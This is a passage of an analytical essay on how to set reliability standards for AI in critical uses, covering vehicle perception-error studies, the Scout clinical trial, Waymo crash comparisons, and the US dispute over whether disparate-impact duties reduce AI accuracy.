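The fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona illustrates the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the car first detected a pedestrian walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact. Its sensors then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so the software never determined her path. They add that the car combined its sensor data particularly badly and that better methods are now in use, although nobody yet knows how to assure them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proposes one approach, in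 which a formally verified safety layer constrains the learned layer and exchanges information with it.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how perception errors affect collisions. They use "hallucination" to mean a false perception by a vehicle, not a false statement by a language model. Their simulated car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five other cars with right of way crossed its path. In 9,661 runs, they enabled errors that could hide a car, add one that wasn't there, block part of the view, shift the cars' positions or delay the information. In another 8,695 runs without these errors, about one crossing in 100 ended in a collision.

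The odds of a collision did not change significantly when the probability of an injected error was 1% or 5%. They were 2.4 times the baseline at 10%, 3.5 times at 25% and 8.5 times at 50%.

The results at 1% and 5% do not show that these error rates are safe. In half of the test conditions, the program made a single random draw at the start of each run, so at 1% about 99 runs in 100 had no injected error. In the other half, it drew again about every 15 milliseconds, which at 1% would produce a brief error every 1.5 seconds on average, and the next reading could often correct it. The uncertainty is also large. At 5%, the data are compatible with anything from a 36% fall in the odds to a 53% rise.

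The kind of error mattered too. Hiding a car or blocking part of the view raised the odds about fivefold, and conditions with errors that lasted the whole run were more dangerous than those with brief errors. Yet hiding or inventing the third car in the line reduced the odds to about a quarter of the baseline. Engineers can therefore learn little about harm from one component's error rate unless they also know which errors occur, how long they last and whether the rest of the system corrects them. A false diagnosis in a medical record is more like a lasting error than a brief one, because it stays there until somebody notices.

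Nascimento and colleagues also found that the average closest distance to another car fell from 8.6 metres to about 7 metres at every error probability, including 1%. The injected errors alone cannot explain this drop, so something else must have differed from the baseline runs. In the conditions with one draw per run, the distance fell by 1.73 metres on average, although only about 18% of those runs should have contained an error. If the other runs had matched the baseline, the distance in runs with an error would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the entire baseline distance.

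The rise in collisions is more convincing because it also appears among only the runs with the error program switched on. In those runs, the odds of a collision were about 13 times higher at 50% than at 1%. The exact figures apply only to this junction and the study's simplified driving software.

### One developer's position on autonomous weapons

At least one leading AI developer has said that its own technology is too unreliable for a safety-critical use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (February 2026) wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic refused to supply its models for this purpose, saying that doing so would put soldiers and civilians at risk.

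The refusal was part of a contract dispute. The US Department of War wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models, while Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* repeated the point about reliability after Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic was risking government business, which makes its doubts more credible. But neither statement gives an error rate or a test result, so both are evidence only of the developer's judgement.

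Amodei is more open to future use than Bloomfield and Rushby are. He says fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, and Anthropic offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable. In his view, better models with proper oversight and safeguards might eventually qualify. Bloomfield and Rushby would also want grounds for confidence beyond what testing alone could provide.

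A guard would solve only part of the problem. It could stop a weapon from firing outside a defined area, much as it keeps an aircraft near a dam, but no simple measurement establishes whether a person inside that area is a soldier, a civilian or someone trying to surrender.

### Decisions that no simple rule can check

Many civilian decisions pose the same difficulty. A guard can block a drug dose above a fixed maximum, but it cannot determine whether a patient's chest pain is angina without diagnosing the patient itself. In a benefits claim, it can compare the applicant's income with the legal limit, but deciding whether an illness prevents someone from working requires judgement.

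*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI agents that change cloud computing systems. Conventional guards enforce formal constraints, while checks for mistakes of meaning remain probabilistic. These checks also make errors, so someone must again decide what error rate is acceptable.

Simple rules can still check some generated text. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a product from their company, FlowX.AI, that looks for each extracted value in the source document and checks that related figures agree. If it cannot verify important values, it passes the document to a person. They illustrate the method with made-up figures for a fictional insurer, so the paper does not show how well the method works in practice.

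Such a check might have caught the false diabetes diagnosis in the London man's record if the hospital's letter did not mention diabetes. A simple word search would have missed the false diagnosis of demyelination, because the word appears in "null demyelination". Searching for the values in a summary also cannot reveal facts that the summary leaves out.

Guards offer less protection against discriminatory bias, which the nine agencies explicitly leave out of their guidance. A guard that examines one decision at a time cannot detect disparate impact. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest rerunning a case with the person's race or sex changed and comparing the results. This can reveal some disparate treatment, but they call the assurance weak.

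A guard also needs a safe fallback. A train can stop, and a turbine can shut down if the grid has enough power without it. There is no equivalent for a patient with chest pain, because withholding an answer can delay urgent treatment. The usual fallback is a person, who may also miss the error or, as in the night clinic, may not be there.

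## The view that AI should be judged against current human practice

People who hold this view would let an institution use an AI system when it gives better results than the people now doing the work, even if it still makes many mistakes. How often those people are wrong matters because they are the alternative to the system. Doctors miss diagnoses, clerks reject valid claims, drivers hit pedestrians, and any of them can discriminate.

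This view has outspoken supporters in road safety. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, argued that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard" for autonomous vehicles. He complained that people expect these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers, whose record includes more than 36,000 deaths a year on US roads. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) presents an analysis by Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, as a case for considering driverless cars a public health breakthrough.

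Few supporters of minimum requirements demand perfection, so the dispute is about systems that make fewer errors than people but more than a fixed limit allows. Suppose nurses on an emergency phone line miss 5% of strokes and a triage model misses 2%. A rule that allows at most 1% would bar the model. Among 1,000 callers having a stroke, the nurses would miss 50 and the model 20, so the rule would leave 30 more people without a timely diagnosis.

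Comparison with human practice can also be stricter than a fixed limit. If nurses missed 0.5% of strokes and the model missed 0.8%, the model would meet a 1% limit but do worse than the nurses it replaced.

### How to design a comparison

In a fair comparison, the AI and the people handle the same cases, or cases of equal difficulty. Otherwise a hospital could give the AI its simplest patients and then find that the AI makes fewer mistakes. The same experts should mark both sets of work without knowing which is which.

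Researchers must also decide beforehand how much worse than current human practice the AI may do, because a trial with a limited number of cases cannot prove that two methods are exactly equal. In a non-inferiority trial, this limit is called the margin, and it is the largest loss of quality the researchers would accept in return for a benefit such as speed. They then estimate the difference in quality and calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences compatible with the data. The AI passes only if the whole interval is better than the margin.

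Suppose the margin allows an AI to score up to 0.5 points lower than doctors on a ten-point scale. An AI that scores 0.1 points higher on average, with a confidence interval from −0.7 to 0.9, fails because the data cannot rule out a loss of more than 0.5 points. This requirement protects against the common mistake of running a tiny trial, finding no significant difference and concluding that the AI is as good as a doctor.

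Repeated comparisons need a stable reference point. If a hospital compares each new tool only with the previous one, five replacements could each pass despite a loss of 0.3 points, lowering quality by 1.5 points in total. The hospital should also measure results separately for each group of patients, which takes many more cases than measuring an overall average.

### The Scout trial

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues used a non-inferiority design to test Scout, a tool that Duke University's health system built on OpenAI's language models. Scout searches a patient's record, writes the summary a clinician asks for, and links each statement to its source.

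Seven senior physicians from different specialties each wrote a realistic task, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion, and chose ten patient records for it. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff then completed ten cases each, five with Scout and five with the record system alone. The researchers randomised who used Scout first. They removed names and standardised the layout before the physician who wrote each task marked the results.

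| Score out of 10 | Without Scout | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

The margin was a loss of 0.5 points, so Scout passed on all three measures. The typical time per case fell 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03. The higher completeness score suggests that staff using Scout left out less.

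Gao and colleagues chose 0.5 because it is half the distance between neighbouring grades, and the physicians agreed that nobody would notice such a small loss in practice. On the accuracy scale, an 8 means no clinically significant errors and a 7 means one error of moderate clinical relevance, or several minor ones. An average loss of 0.5 could mean that half the summaries had dropped from an 8 to a 7, which a patient might well notice. The actual result was better, with a loss of only 0.2 even at the lower end of the interval.

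An average can also hide a rare but serious failure. Staff produced 100 summaries with Scout. If the grade for one of them had fallen from 8 to 1, which means a summary is almost entirely wrong, the average would have dropped by only 0.07.

The trial compared staff using Scout with staff working alone, so it does not show how accurate Scout would be if nobody checked its work. An automated check of 70 Scout outputs flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies. But when the researchers examined five outputs by hand, they found support in the record for 11 of the 17 claims the check had flagged. They did not report the same check for work done without Scout, so it is unclear whether the tool increased or reduced false statements.

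The team that developed Scout also ran the trial, at one health system and with one marker per specialty. The trial measured the quality of paperwork, not patient outcomes. It reported no results by patients' race, sex, age or disability, and probably had too few cases to do so with useful precision. For a group that made up a quarter of the cases, the confidence intervals would be roughly twice as wide. The interval for accuracy would run from about −0.6 to 1.0, which would fail the test even if the average gain were the same.

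### Fewer errors, but worse ones

A comparison also needs a way to weigh errors by severity. Suppose doctors write 10,000 hospital summaries and make 490 minor errors, such as attributing a finding to the wrong visit, and 10 severe ones, such as recording that a patient with a penicillin allergy has none. An AI writes summaries for the same patients and makes 280 minor errors and 20 severe ones. The AI makes fewer errors in total, 300 compared with the doctors' 500, but twice as many severe ones.

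If a minor error counts as 1 and a severe error as *w*, the doctors' total is 490 + 10*w* and the AI's is 280 + 20*w*. The two totals are equal when *w* is 21.

| Weight of a severe error | Doctors' total | AI's total | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | AI |
| 10 | 590 | 480 | AI |
| 21 | 700 | 700 | Equal |
| 50 | 990 | 1,280 | Doctors |

Someone who would accept 50 misattributed findings to prevent one missed allergy should choose doctors over the AI. Every row uses the same data, so the choice depends on a judgement about the relative harm of the two errors, which a trial cannot settle.

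Marking scales contain such judgements even when nobody states them as weights. On the Scout trial's accuracy scale, a summary with one or two minor inaccuracies scores 8 out of 10, and one with a wrong allergy status scores 6. The dangerous summary loses 4 points and the other loses 2, so in the average, one wrong allergy status counts the same as two summaries with minor inaccuracies. If each error in the example fell in a different summary, this scale would favour the AI by a wide margin.

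One remedy is to compare severe errors separately and require the AI to be no worse than humans on those. The AI in the example would then fail despite making fewer errors overall.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published a much larger comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent.

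Both rates fell, so the verdict here, unlike the one in the hospital example, does not depend on how much worse a serious injury is than a minor one.

Driverless taxis and human drivers cannot be compared on exactly the same journeys, so Waymo estimated the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage in the areas where it operates, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human figure because US safety officials estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.56, but the reduction would still be about 74%.

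Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion by another method. For *Rise of the machines*, they read reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The study was independent, although it relied on Waymo's own mileage figures.

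The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure is based on two crashes. The rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was about 76% lower, which shows how much the choice of outcome can affect a comparison.

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which partly explains the low injury rate. Fewer injuries are a benefit for public health, but that benefit could shrink or disappear if empty taxis add traffic. The low rate also does not show that a passenger is 81% safer in a Waymo.

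Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would be involved in only about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's main figures group deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show how many lives the cars save.

The human figures also exclude freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard". Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars on city streets. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that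 Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of which had no fix yet.

The freeway ban and the 82% figure are compatible. A car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything adds nothing to the crash count, even if it endangers road workers. Someone who favours judging AI against current human practice could support the ban because Waymo had not shown that its cars were safer than human drivers on freeways, while opposing a ban on city streets. They would also want to know how often human drivers enter closures and what happens when former Waymo passengers travel by freeway with a human driver instead.

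### Objections and replies

Critics object that a model repeats its errors, whereas human errors vary. A faulty update could affect Waymo's whole fleet overnight, and an average over past miles is weak evidence about that risk because many of those miles were driven with earlier software. One update can also fix every car, but that is reassuring only if the developer tests each version before release. Waymo says it does this through a separate safety review, and that its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether the cars are "safe enough".

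This view is also hard to apply because institutions often do not know how many errors people make. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, estimated that a Stanford tool produced 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary of a patient's record. A hospital cannot judge whether the tool is worse than its doctors until someone counts errors in the doctors' summaries in the same way. Supporters can answer that institutions should measure human work too, but a fixed limit can be applied before they do.

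Even with good data, people disagree about which humans to use as the reference. Teoh and colleagues point out that their human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". David Harkey, president of the IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The average is the right reference for predicting what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary traffic, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a comparison with sober professional drivers.

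AI can also make responsibility harder to assign. A patient knows whom to blame for a false diagnosis written by a doctor, but if the doctor approved an AI's false diagnosis, the doctor, the hospital and the developer can each blame the others. After the London man's false diabetes diagnosis, the health service representative blamed the reviewer's mistake, although the software had fabricated the diagnosis. Supporters reply that the law can make the operator pay, and for a driverless taxi this may be simpler than deciding which of two drivers was careless. The problem is more serious for tools that advise people, but it is a reason to settle liability before deployment rather than evidence that the tools cause more harm.

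An average improvement can also hide worse results for one group. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 10% of eligible benefit claims from every group, while a model wrongly refuses 5% of the 900 eligible claims from the majority and 20% of the 100 from a minority. With the model, wrongful refusals fall from 100 to 65 overall but double from 10 to 20 for the minority.

Waymo publishes some results by type of road user, including 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. The data from Teoh and colleagues included only three crashes with cyclists, so they were compatible with anything from a 62% lower rate to one 3.7 times as high. Neither comparison shows whether the benefit differs by the race, age or disability of the people outside the car.

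Supporters can require the AI to do no worse for any group, which would exclude the benefits model. But this does not settle what to do about existing discrimination. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 12% of eligible disabled applicants and 4% of others, and another model wrongly refuses 9% and 3%. Both groups gain, but disabled applicants are still three times as likely to be wrongly refused. A supporter of comparison would use this model, because rejecting it leaves more disabled people without money they are owed. A supporter of a fixed minimum could answer that an unjustified gap is not acceptable just because the previous one was wider in percentage points.

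### Evidence that would change minds

Supporters of judging AI against current human practice should become more cautious if gains in trials disappeared in ordinary use, for instance because busy staff stopped checking the AI's work. They should also be more cautious if severe errors appeared only after millions of uses, or if one group consistently fared worse with the AI. A hospital could look for all three problems after deployment by continuing to check the accuracy of a random sample of cases, with and without the AI.

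Supporters of a fixed limit should reconsider it if an independent trial found that a system exceeding the limit prevented deaths or serious harm in every group large enough to measure, and the benefit lasted through several software updates. The Waymo results come closest to meeting these conditions, but only for city streets. The Scout trial falls much further short, because faster, more complete paperwork may or may not improve anyone's health.

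## The view that duties to prevent disparate impact make AI less accurate

The Trump administration wants AI to be accurate and opposes disparate treatment, but it objects to the duty to prevent disparate impact. Officials argue that developers who are liable for unequal outcomes will alter truthful outputs to make the outcomes more equal, and that failing to disclose the change deceives users.

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default. The model's best estimates average 8% for one group and 12% for another, because the second group has lower incomes and more debt. A developer who fears a lawsuit could adjust the estimates until both groups average 10%. The bank would then reject some applicants who would have repaid and lend to others who would default, without knowing why its losses had risen. If preventing disparate impact means making such adjustments,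 a limit on bias conflicts with a limit on false outputs.

### How the argument entered federal policy

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a threat to reliable AI because DEI "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". Its first example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers because, according to the order, its developer had trained it to put DEI ahead of accuracy.

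That example supports part of the argument, because a picture of a Founding Father with the wrong race is a false output caused by a deliberate design choice. But the order's three examples all concern chatbots and image generators, not decisions about credit, medical care or work, where disparate impact does most of its harm.

Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This amounts to a general duty to limit hallucination, though the order sets no numerical limit. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

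The budget office turned these principles into purchasing rules in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). New federal contracts for language models must include terms on both principles, whatever the model's intended use, although national security systems are exempt. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and test scores, user guides, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

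An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with regulation by any government other than the US federal government, which could reveal whether a state law had led the vendor to alter its model.

The memo sets no maximum error rate, and Hickok (2026) objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves. A model could also pass a test for political slant while missing illness more often in women than in men. To address that kind of bias, agencies still depend on M-25-21, the earlier memo that requires them to plan how to guard against unlawful discrimination in high-impact uses.

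On the day the budget office issued M-26-04, Trump extended the argument to state law with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". When the FTC (2026) announced its response, it gave Colorado's AI law as an example, saying the law appeared to coerce companies into advancing the state's ideological objectives.

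### How the FTC separates hallucination from steering

The FTC responded on 7 July with its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). At the end of August the official record still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out.

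The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies represent, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to achieve users' objectives as faithfully and accurately as technology and resources allow, and consumers reasonably believe this. A company therefore misleads consumers if it secretly steers outputs towards another objective. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

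A company could avoid liability by telling users about the other objective, but a line buried in the terms of service might not be enough. Wanting to comply with state law would not be a defence. The FTC believes federal law would override a state law that required conduct that broke the federal ban on deception.

The FTC treats hallucination differently. It does not consider a false statement caused by the limits of the technology deceptive in itself, but a company may break the law by misrepresenting how often its model hallucinates. This distinction suits a law about what sellers tell buyers, but it would not work as a minimum requirement for critical systems. A vendor could sell an AI scribe that invents a finding in every tenth note as long as the vendor told the clinic, and that disclosure would not help the patients whose notes contain false findings.

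By the same reasoning, the FTC's theory does not cover unintended bias. Suppose a model overstates one group's risk because its developer had too few records for that group. The theory would not apply, however inaccurate the scores were, because nobody steered the model. Correcting the error should also be lawful under the theory, because users wanted accurate scores. The FTC objects to corrections that make scores less accurate, so its case depends on how often disparate-impact duties lead developers to make them.

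### What Colorado required

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one. Developers and the companies that use their systems had a duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Companies using the systems also had to adopt a risk-management policy, complete an impact assessment and tell consumers about the AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the law with "reservations" and urged legislators to fine-tune it before it took effect.

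The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait. The administration objects to the word "impact", but "unlawful" limits its scope. Because a justified difference in outcomes is generally lawful, a bank that uses accurate credit scores could have a defence even if its approval rates differed between groups. The law also required reasonable care rather than a guarantee of equal outcomes.

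The FTC is partly concerned about incentives. On its reading, the 2024 law could make a developer responsible for disparate impact that arose from a customer's foreseeable use of the system. A developer often cannot tell how each customer will use a score or whether a court will accept the customer's justification. The developer might therefore shrink the gap between groups in advance, even if this made the system somewhat less accurate, because that is cheaper than a lawsuit. This is the most plausible part of the administration's case, since developers could respond this way even if the law never required a false output.

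In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 law with Senate Bill 26-189, *Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The new law drops the duty on discrimination and relies on disclosure, according to a Tech Times headline cited by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), a civil rights organisation. The FTC still objects that an AI company could be liable for discriminatory outcomes that its customers cause. Elon Musk's company xAI has also gone to court over Colorado's AI law.

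Neither version of Colorado's law had taken effect by the end of July 2026, and the EU AI Act's requirements on bias in high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so there is no evidence yet from either law of how developers respond to such duties. The Lawyers' Committee adds that the FTC cites no documented case in which a company deceived a user by trying to comply with civil rights protections or a state AI law. The incentive may be real, but there is no evidence that it has changed any model's outputs.

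### What civil rights groups reply

The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, answers that anti-discrimination law regulates conduct. It agrees with critics of regulation that the US Constitution protects many of a developer's choices about what a chatbot may say. But it argues that deciding who gets a job, a home or a loan is conduct, which governments can regulate just as they regulate medical procedures or outdoor fires. On this view, a law against discriminatory refusals does not compel a "false result".

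This reply is more convincing for the lender or employer who makes the decision than for a developer who sells only a score. "This applicant has a 12% chance of default" is a factual claim, and it leads to a refusal only when the lender applies a threshold. The distinction between speech and conduct also doesn't settle whether these duties make decisions less accurate, because a lawful regulation of conduct can still do so.

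Second, the groups argue that biased systems are often inaccurate, so correcting the bias improves them. The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, although the men were not better qualified. The Lawyers' Committee points to facial recognition that is less accurate for women and for Black and Asian people. The British laboratory tests found the same problem in the police system.

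The FTC has itself acted against inaccurate screening tools. It brought a case against RealPage, whose tenant-screening tool sometimes wrongly linked applicants to criminal records, and announced a similar settlement with RentGrow in July 2026. Both cases relied on a law about the accuracy of consumer reports, so they show that a rule against false records can protect tenants without any finding of discrimination. They do not show which groups the errors harmed most.

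The Lawyers' Committee also argues that automated systems cannot reliably forecast human behaviour, which would mean there is little accuracy to lose. But a score that is unreliable for individuals can still predict better than chance across thousands of people, and altering such a score loses some of that accuracy. If a score predicts no better than chance, it is better to stop using it for everyone than to alter it.

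*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from the privacy research group EPIC, challenges the FTC's account of what consumers expect. It argues that people expect companies to obey the law, including civil rights law, so compliance cannot deceive them. It cites a poll in which 75% of respondents wanted proof of non-discrimination from any company whose AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The poll measures what people want from regulation, which is not quite the same as what they believe about a product they are using.

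EPIC adds that discriminatory AI probably breaks the FTC's rule against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Applicants usually cannot choose which software screens them. The FTC reasoned similarly when it acted against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition without testing how accurate its matches were. Accuracy still matters under the third condition, though, because a lender could defend an unequal result by showing that its score prevents defaults that hurt other borrowers.

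The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* accepts that a tool that accurately measures skills might be better than a person who relies on stereotypes or favours friends.

### Whether disclosure would solve the problem

Sayyed (2026) responds partly favourably in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, hosted by the technology policy group TechFreedom. He agrees that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know when its designers had a materially different objective. He also agrees that good motives do not excuse deception and that companies cannot hide a disclosure in fine print. He would keep and expand the distinction between steering and hallucination.

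Sayyed thinks the FTC assumes too much. It infers a promise of undistorted answers partly from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which few people would take as a factual claim. It also cites a figure that more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. He thinks this shows that people rely on AI, but not what they believe about its training. He also finds the FTC's examples one-sided, because it exempts undisclosed safety refusals but treats undisclosed efforts at equity as suspect.

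Sayyed rejects the claim that federal law overrides Colorado's. He argues that a company could adjust its system to comply with state law and avoid deceiving users by telling them about the change. If a state law unconstitutionally forces companies to change expressive outputs, he says, the remedy is a First Amendment challenge.

Telling users that a model's scores have been adjusted to prevent disparate impact avoids deceiving them, but it does not restore the lost accuracy. Applicants whom a bank refuses because of less accurate scores still go without loans. Sayyed also complains that the FTC never defines "accuracy". His concern is with requests that have no single right answer, such as advice about a marriage, but the same problem arises with numerical predictions, because a score can be accurate about what it measures and still mislead a user who needs to know something else.

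### When a better target improves accuracy

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports such a problem in a commercial program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated nurse. The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that expensive patients needed the most help.

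The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but at the same score Black patients were sicker. At the score that triggered automatic selection, they had about 26% more chronic conditions. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so cost understated their needs.

The researchers then trained new models to predict different targets for the same patients. They looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

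| What the model predicted | Share of all costs found | Share of all active chronic conditions found | Share of selected patients who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients and increased the chronic illness identified by 41%, without adjusting anyone's score because of race. When the researchers worked with the developer on a target that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

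The second model is worse by the original measure, however, because it finds less of the cost. An insurer that wanted only to forecast spending could truthfully say that the change reduced accuracy, while a hospital looking for its sickest patients would see an improvement. The FTC's test would produce different results for these two users, even with the same model and patients.

### When equal outcomes reduce accuracy

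In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues kept the predicted outcome fixed and changed only the rule for acting on the scores. Using records from Broward County, Florida, they estimated how likely defendants were to commit a violent crime if released before trial, then compared rules that would each detain 30% of defendants.

The rule that prevents the most violent crime detains everyone above a single risk threshold, whatever their race. If another rule detains someone with a 20% risk and releases someone with a 30% risk, swapping the two lowers the expected number of violent offenders by 0.1 without changing the number of detainees. Every rule except a single threshold allows such a swap.

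A larger share of Black defendants were above that threshold, so equalising outcomes required a different threshold for each race. The researchers estimated how much worse separate thresholds would perform than the single threshold.

| What the rule made equal for Black and White defendants | Estimated increase in violent crime | Share of detainees below the single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 9% | 17% |
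| False positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Detention rates among people with the same number of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

About one in six people detained under the first rule would have been released if the court had ignored race. Victims of the additional crimes would be harmed too. These results support the administration's claim that equalising outcomes can make decisions less effective at achieving their stated goal. They also show that the harm depends on which fairness measure a rule requires, and the measures generally cannot all be met at once.

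An important weakness of the estimates is that they rely on records of arrests rather than crimes. If police arrested Black people more readily than White people for the same conduct, the data would overstate Black defendants' risk and therefore the downside of equal treatment. To have this effect, the bias would have to be present in arrests for violent crime, where police may have less discretion than over minor offences.

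The rules in the study are also stricter than most disparate-impact law. A duty to justify a gap, or to use an equally good method with a smaller gap, would not usually force a court or a lender to equalise its results. If two models predict equally well, choosing the one with the smaller gap does not reduce accuracy. The Florida results therefore estimate the effect of a requirement that Colorado's 2024 law did not clearly impose, though a cautious developer might have acted as if it did.

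### How to tell the cases apart

The two studies do not contradict each other. The hospital program used the wrong target, so the correction added information about patients' needs. The Florida study took the risk estimates as given, so equalising outcomes could only move decisions away from those estimates.

A lending example shows how both effects can occur in the same data. A lender can make 100 loans and has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Its score puts 60 people from group A and 40 from group B in a safer class, with a 5% risk of default. Everyone else has a 20% risk. If the lender lends only to the safer class, the expected number of defaults is 5. If it instead makes 50 loans to each group, it must replace ten safer applicants from group A with ten riskier applicants from group B, and expected defaults rise to 6.5.

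Now suppose the lender also collects rent records and learns that 20 of the 60 riskier applicants in group B have always paid their rent on time and have only a 3% risk of default. The records don't change the risk estimates for group A. The lender can make its first 20 loans to these people and choose the other 80 borrowers at random from the safer class. The better data reduce expected defaults to 4.6 and also narrow the gap between the groups, because group B now receives about 52 loans instead of 40.

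The original score was correct on average, since people with the same score defaulted equally often in both groups. A lender comparing defaults at each score would therefore have found no fault in it. That comparison can reveal a biased score, but it cannot prove that a gap between the groups is unavoidable, so the lender also has to find out whether better information would change the ranking.

| Cause of the gap | Effect of correcting it | Evidence to look for |
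|---|---|---|
| The target is a poor substitute for the real goal, as cost was for illness | Improves accuracy about the real goal | One group does worse on the real goal at the same score |
| The model has too little information about one group | Improves accuracy | New records or features improve predictions for that group on fresh cases |
| A feature does not predict the outcome, as with a career break that has no effect on nursing | Costs little or nothing | Predictions are just as good without the feature |
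| Past outcomes were recorded unfairly | May improve accuracy even if the records suggest a loss | A separate measure of the outcome, such as a survey of crime victims, shows a smaller gap |
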